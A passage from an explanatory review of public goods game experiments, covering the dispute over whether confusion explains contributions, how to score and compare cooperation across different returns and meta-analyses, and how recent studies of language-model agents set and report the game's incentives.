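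None of these people could have been responding to the benefit to others, yet the return had a large effect on them. Unlike the players in the logit model, such learners might also respond to group size, because having more partners makes earnings vary more and so makes the cost of contributing harder to notice. Burton-Chellew and West looked for the same pattern in 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. Contributions fell faster where a player's own contribution had more influence on their earnings, as expected if people were learning from their earnings.

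### The dispute over confusion

If people contribute because they do not know how to earn the most, telling them how should reduce contributions. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants explicitly which strategies maximise individual income and group income, and left others to work it out. The information had no statistically significant effect on the tables of conditional contributions, on ordinary contributions or on what people expected from others. This is some evidence against the confusion account, although participants may have read the information without understanding it.

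In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained participants more thoroughly. Participants had to answer ten questions about the game correctly, with feedback, before they could continue. Afterwards, only 2.5% in one experiment and 4% in the other failed a question about how to maximise their own earnings. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, play the crucial role in games with other people.

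The title of that paper overstates its evidence. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of the people in the second experiment failed a different question, which Burton-Chellew and colleagues had used in 2016. It asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no. The question that nearly everyone passed asked for the best contribution when the others contribute 30 units.

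Someone can answer the second question correctly and still get the first wrong. They may have learned that zero is the answer to such questions without seeing that it is the answer in every case, or, as Strømland and colleagues suggest, they may believe that their choice can influence the others within the round. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between failing the harder question and a person's behavioural type, but with only 72 people they could easily have missed one. Strømland and colleagues cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a question much like the easier one, despite having passed a quiz. Confused people in that study behaved differently from the rest.

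Struwe and colleagues asked people whether they understood the game. This is a weaker test than either question, because people who misunderstand a game may not know it.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues could not show that the training had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with the usual, briefer instructions. They also note that the trained participants still contributed substantial amounts to computers, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to social norms.

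Much of the disagreement is about why people give tokens to a machine. If they do it out of confusion, researchers are right to subtract these contributions from the ones people make to humans, but if they do it out of a habit of sharing, the subtraction removes some real cooperation. Fosgaard and Wengström cite an earlier finding that favours confusion, in which people gave less to computers when the instructions called contributions "donations" instead of "investments". People with a habit of sharing should give at least as much when asked for a "donation", whereas people trying to make money may think an "investment" is a good idea. But the word "donation" may just have reminded people that there was nobody to donate to.

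Wang and colleagues answered both criticisms. In *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) they argue that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for future experiments, but it does not show how much confusion there was in earlier ones, most of which used much less training.

Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, reject the choice between the two explanations. They placed bots that always cooperate into groups of people and varied whether the people knew about them. Participants cooperated more in response to the bots and showed some willingness to help others at their own expense, but they also took opportunities to raise their own earnings.

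## Scoring cooperation and comparing studies

A researcher can judge how well a group cooperates by how much it contributes or how much it earns. Among groups playing the same linear game, the two measures always give the same ranking, but if the groups play games with different returns, the rankings can be opposite.

### Contributions and captured gains

A group that contributes G tokens in total earns ne + (nm − 1)G. It would earn ne if nobody contributed, so its gain over universal free riding is (nm − 1)G. If everyone contributes everything, G equals ne and the gain is (nm − 1)ne. Dividing one gain by the other gives

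share of the gap captured = (nm − 1)G / ((nm − 1)ne) = G / (ne),

which is the average contribution rate. If four players with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.5 contribute 40 tokens between them, they earn 120, halfway between 80 and 160. It does not matter who gives the tokens. Two full contributors and two free riders capture the same half of the gap as four players who give 10 each, although the first group's earnings are unequal.

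The identity holds only when every token adds the same amount to the total. Two contributors out of four capture 17% of the possible gain in the earlier game where the multiplier rises from 1 to 4 with the number of contributors, and 80% in the game where it falls from 4.8 to 3. The identity also fails when players can punish one another, because punishment reduces earnings without changing contributions.

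Some games require players to give something. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet's *Institutions and Cooperation* therefore measures contributions as a share of the range of possible contributions. If players must give at least 5 of their 20 tokens and give 10 on average, they have given half their endowment but only a third of the 15 tokens they were free to give or keep.

### The same score in different games

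The contribution rate leaves out how much the group gained. With four players and 20 tokens each, a group that contributes half its tokens gains 2 tokens per player at a return of 0.3 and 20 at a return of 0.75. Raw earnings have the opposite fault, because a high return can make an uncooperative group rich:

| Return | Contribution rate | Earnings per player | Gain over universal free riding | Share of maximum earnings |
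|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 20 | 0 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 22 | 2 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 24 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 20 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 26 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 40 | 20 | 67% |

The group that gives 15% at the higher return earns more than the group that gives everything at the lower one. It would earn more at any contribution rate above 10%.

The measure in the last column gives a group of complete free riders different scores at the two returns, 83% at one and 33% at the other. Like the price of anarchy, it also changes with any fixed payment. Giving every player 20 extra tokens raises the free riders' scores to 91% and 50%. The share of the gap is unaffected because it first subtracts the free-riding earnings, which include the fixed payment.

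### What a contribution reveals at each return

When m is close to 1/n, a fully cooperative group earns almost the same as a group that contributes nothing. At a return of 0.26, four players with 20 tokens each earn 20.8 if they all contribute everything and 20 if nobody does. An estimate of the contribution rate based on earnings rounded to the nearest token could be wrong by more than 60 percentage points. Contributions are still informative, because each player who contributes everything earns 14.8 tokens less than they would by contributing nothing.

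When m is close to 1, earnings separate the groups clearly, but contributing shows little willingness to sacrifice, since at a return of 0.99 full contribution lowers a player's earnings by only 0.2 tokens. In the simple model of altruism, someone who contributes at a return of 0.26 must value another player's token at least 0.95 times as much as their own, while at 0.99 a weight of 0.003 is enough.

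Free riding is more informative when the return is high. A player who keeps everything at a return of 0.26 may still be quite generous. One who does so at 0.99 denies the others almost 3 tokens for each hundredth of a token saved, which suggests indifference, spite, very low expectations or a misunderstanding. Errors make both contributions and free riding harder to interpret, since in the logit model mistaken contributions become more common as players lose less by making them.

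Two groups with the same contribution rate at different returns have therefore not shown the same willingness to cooperate. A difference in rates also does not show that the groups themselves differ if they faced different returns. Van den Berg's participants all came from the same online labour market, yet first-round contributions were 30 points higher at the highest return than at the lowest. If one laboratory had tested students at the lowest return and another had tested office workers at the highest, a reader of both papers might have concluded that office workers are more cooperative than students.

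### How meta-analyses adjust for the incentives

This problem arises on a large scale in meta-analyses. *The Cooperation Databank* contains 2,636 studies of social dilemmas from 1958 to 2017, with 356,283 participants. The studies are coded so that researchers can select and combine them, but they differ in their incentives as well as their participants and rules.

*Institutions and Cooperation* uses 2,340 records from the databank in a regression that predicts the log odds of cooperation from the K index, group size, communication, sanctions, the participants' average age and other features. K is higher when self-interest and the common interest conflict less. Its coefficient is 0.887, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.708 to 1.065. For example, raising the return from 0.3 to 0.75 in a group of four raises K from 0.125 to 0.8. If cooperation was 40% before, the model predicts about 55%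 afterwards.

That prediction is for games without communication. Where players could talk, the coefficient is smaller by 0.697, so the same change in the return would raise cooperation only from 40% to about 43%. Subtracting the same K adjustment from every study would therefore overcorrect the ones with communication.

K explains about 1.8% of the variation in cooperation beyond what the characteristics of the papers, methods and samples explain, so adjusting for K leaves most of the differences between studies unexplained. The return may still matter, because the share of variation K explains depends on how much the incentives differ between studies as well as on how strongly people respond to them.

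The result also depends on the measure. In a separate analysis of 1,110 records from linear public goods games, Jin and colleagues replaced K with the return and added its interaction with group size, because return and group size often change together. The coefficient on the return was 0.729. Ignoring the interaction, which was small and not significant, raising the return from 0.3 to 0.75 increases cooperation from 40% to about 48%, rather than to 55% as with K. Part of the difference may arise because only the larger dataset includes prisoner's dilemmas.

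Adjusting for K treats some different games as equivalent. Games with four players and a return of 0.44, eight players and 0.25, or 100 players and 0.023 all have a K of about 0.4. If people respond to something other than K, such as the MPCR distance, differences between those games will remain after the adjustment and may look like differences between people. A straight-line adjustment also doesn't capture the plateau that van den Berg and colleagues found at high returns.

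Changes over time raise the same issue. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* combines 511 American studies conducted between 1956 and 2017. Later studies tended to have a lower K (the correlation with the year was −0.15), which made their dilemmas slightly harder. Ignoring this would tend to hide a rise in cooperation. But the coefficient on the year was 0.006 with no controls and 0.005 with K and several other controls, so adjusting made little difference overall. Discover Magazine's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* gives the adjusted cooperation rates as 38% in 1956 and 46% in 2017.

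That whole rise is about as large as the effect of raising the return from 0.3 to 0.75 in a group of four. A coefficient of 0.005 over 61 years adds about 0.3 to the log odds. K has a coefficient of 0.44 in the same regression, so the change in return also adds about 0.3. A comparison of studies that used different returns could therefore show a six-decade rise in cooperation where there was none, or hide a real one.

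The analysis left out 35 records in which K or the MPCR was not between 0 and 1. For K, these limits match the dilemma range, because K is negative when the return is below 1/n and greater than 1 when the return is above 1. The limits are too loose for the MPCR. For example, they allow a return of 0.2, but at that return every contribution in a group of four lowers the group's total earnings.

Comparisons within a study avoid much of this problem, because all participants come from the same pool and get nearly the same instructions. Jin and colleagues also combined the results of studies that each varied a feature of the dilemma, and the combined results largely agreed with the regressions.

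### Choosing the returns and the endowment

An experiment on how people respond to the return needs to test several values, most of them in the range where contributions are likely to change. For groups of three, the results of van den Berg and colleagues suggest values such as 0.37, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, and one around 0.8 to check whether contributions level off. They think their curve is a reasonable first guide for other group sizes, as long as the groups are not too large.

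Returns outside the dilemma range, such as 0.2 and 1.2 for four players, can serve as controls. At 0.2, the giver loses 0.8 for each token contributed and the others gain only 0.6 in total, so even someone who valued other people's tokens as much as their own would keep it. Contributions at this return therefore suggest error or pleasure in giving. At 1.2, contributing a token earns the giver more than keeping it, so holding tokens back suggests error, spite or a dislike of extreme choices.

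A return of exactly 1/n is also useful, because a wish to raise the group's earnings cannot explain contributions at that return. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), a study of language models in moral dilemmas, makes this clear.

To raise the return without widening the gap, the experimenter can set

e = desired gap / (nm − 1).

For four players and a gap of 20 tokens per player, this gives:

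| Return | Endowment | Earnings under full cooperation | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 120 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 30 | 2.5 |

If contributions rise with the return in this design, a larger gap cannot be the reason. But the design makes the temptation to free ride vary more. It is 28 times as large at a return of 0.3 as at 0.75, compared with 2.8 times when the endowment is always 20 tokens. The endowment also grows without limit as the return approaches 1/n, reaching 500 tokens at a return of 0.26. The best plan is to run some groups with a fixed endowment and others with a fixed gap, and see whether contributions respond similarly to the return in both.

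An experimenter who wants to keep the number of tokens fixed can change the value of each token instead. With 20 tokens each, a gap of 20 cents requires tokens worth 5 cents at a return of 0.3, 1 cent at 0.5 and half a cent at 0.75. Changing the value doesn't affect the return, and every player still chooses from the same range of contributions.

*Dilemma of Dilemmas* points out that Isaac and Walker chose their endowments with the earnings under full cooperation in mind. At a return of 0.30, they gave 62 tokens to each member of a group of four and 25 to each member of a group of ten. Full cooperation then paid each player 74.4 cents in the groups of four and 75 cents in the groups of ten. However, the gap between full cooperation and complete free riding was 12.4 cents in the smaller groups and 50 cents in the larger ones. Raising the smaller groups' gap to 50 cents would have taken 250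 tokens per player.

Finally, papers should report the endowment, the group size and the return, because the gap depends on all three. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), each language-model agent can contribute up to 20 tokens at a return of 0.5, as in the four-player example. But the multiplier is 5, which implies ten agents and a gap of 80 tokens each instead of 20. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) calls 1.6 the typical multiplier for public goods games. That multiplier gives a return of 0.8 for two players, 0.4 for four and 0.16 for ten.

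One line showing what each player earns when everyone contributes would make clear which game a study used. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes four-player games with MPCRs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, but also says that total contributions "are multiplied by MPCR and shared equally". Taken literally, this would divide each return by four, to between 0.075 and 0.2, and contributing would lower the group's total earnings in all three games.

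### Language models that play the game

In most of these experiments, several copies of a language model form a group and receive the rules and the history of play as text. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens on average, while conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7.

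The experiment used a single multiplier, so it was not designed to show how the models respond to the return, but the return still varied with the number of agents sharing a pool. Each round, every agent joined one of two institutions, only one of which allowed members to reward and punish each other. Each institution divided its pool among its own members, so the return was 0.23 if all seven agents joined the same institution, 0.4 in an institution with four members and 0.8 in one with two. An agent alone in an institution had a return of 1.6 and therefore faced no dilemma.

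Models whose agents split differently between the institutions therefore faced different returns. A fairer comparison uses the four models whose agents chose the institution with sanctions at least 97% of the time, so their return was nearly always about 0.23. Among these, the reasoning model o3-mini, at its medium setting, contributed 11.1 tokens, while the conventional models GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 contributed 13.7, 14.3 and 18.7. The return cannot explain that difference, but the comparison includes only one reasoning model.

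The experiment also shows how punishment weakens the link between contributions and earnings. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report payoffs of 40 tokens under universal free riding and 52 under full cooperation. Both include a fixed 20 tokens for rewarding and punishing. Without those tokens, the payoffs would be 20 and 32. The gap would still be 12, but the ratio of the full-cooperation payoff to the free-riding payoff would rise from 1.3 to 1.6.

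Without punishment, the agents' average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times their average contribution. GPT-4o's agents almost never punished, and their average payoff of 48.1 is close to the 48.2 this formula gives. Llama's agents contributed the most but earned 46.8 on average, below the formula's 51.2. Each punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three, so about one punishment token per agent per round would account for the shortfall. At its high setting, o3-mini contributed 63% of its tokens and earned 37, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. A ranking of the models by payoff would therefore reflect both how much they cooperated and how much they punished.

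*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares multipliers of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3 in groups of six, which correspond to returns of 0.2, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.5. In each group, three agents followed cooperative instructions and three followed instructions to free ride. A language model rewrote both sets of instructions over up to 30 generations to improve each side's score. The researchers place a multiplier of 3 near the top of the dilemma range, but for six players the range extends to 6.

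Both sides finished with scores between 0.77 and 0.80 at every multiplier. The score is

0.5 × use of the pool + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × free riding within the side.

No agent can die in this game, so survival always adds 0.3, and the highest possible score is 0.8. All the final scores were at or close to 0.8, so a higher return could hardly raise them. Kumar and colleagues caution that the score does not directly measure the contribution rate. The agents could also punish free riders, and their instructions had gone through many rounds of improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to the return without such instructions.

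The return may have mattered earlier in the process. By the fifth generation, the side that began as free riders scored 0.73 at a multiplier of 3, compared with 0.40 at 1.5. But each multiplier had only one evolutionary run, so the difference could be due to chance.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tested whether asking agents what others typically contribute, and what they ought to contribute, would change their behaviour. The agents played in groups of four, with 10 tokens each, at returns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The questions raised contributions by 0.98 tokens at a return of 0.4, 1.06 at 0.5 and 1.22 at 0.8. The researchers found no significant evidence that the effects of this and their other treatments depended on the return (p = 0.886).

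These figures are differences between treatments, not average contributions, so they don't show whether the agents contribute more when the return is higher. If the questions raised contributions from 3 to 4 tokens at a return of 0.4 and from 7 to 8 at 0.8, the effect would be one token at both returns, even though the agents contributed much more at the higher return. The effect would also be the same at both returns if the return made no difference to the agents. The figures do support the claim that the questions work at all three returns.

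*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In each of ten rounds, every agent in a group of three either contributed 10 tokens or kept them. Multipliers of 1.1, 2 and 2.9 gave returns of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.97. Cooperation generally rose with the multiplier for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o, in both English and Vietnamese.

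Selfish players who know the number of rounds should contribute nothing at any of these returns, although the researchers call the rise in contributions consistent with game theory. The rise has the same possible explanations as in people. Contributing left an agent 6.3 tokens worse off at the lowest return but only 0.33 at the highest, so even a slight tendency to cooperate, or a small amount of error, could produce high contributions there. The experiment did not include a return above 1, which might have helped to separate these two explanations.

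Huynh and colleagues also told agents to be cooperative or selfish, and those told to be selfish contributed at most about 2% of the time. The average response to the return therefore depends on the mix of instructions as well as the model. Each curve averages six to ten runs. More runs would show how much one model's output varies by chance, but would not add models to the sample.

Their payoff formula is an agent's income from the pool minus its contribution, which leaves out the 10 tokens that each agent starts with. Universal free riding then gives each agent 0, and full cooperation at a multiplier of 2 gives each agent 10. Including the endowment would not change the gap, but without it the ratio of the cooperative payoff to the free-riding payoff is undefined.

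*Coopshift* (2026), another study of how language models respond to payoffs, draws on human experiments to argue that researchers should specify both which incentive they change and how the players interact. It measures responses over the range of values tested in each game, so its results can depend heavily on that range. If a model's contributions levelled off as people's did in van den Berg's experiment, the model would look responsive to returns between 0.35 and 0.55 but unresponsive to returns between 0.7 and 0.9.

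A clearer test would give a model a single decision in a group of four, with no punishment and no assigned personality, at returns of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 and 1.2. The return of 1.2 is especially useful for testing language models. A model that has learned from textbooks that contributing nothing is rational in a public goods game might give that answer at every return, but it would be wrong at 1.2.
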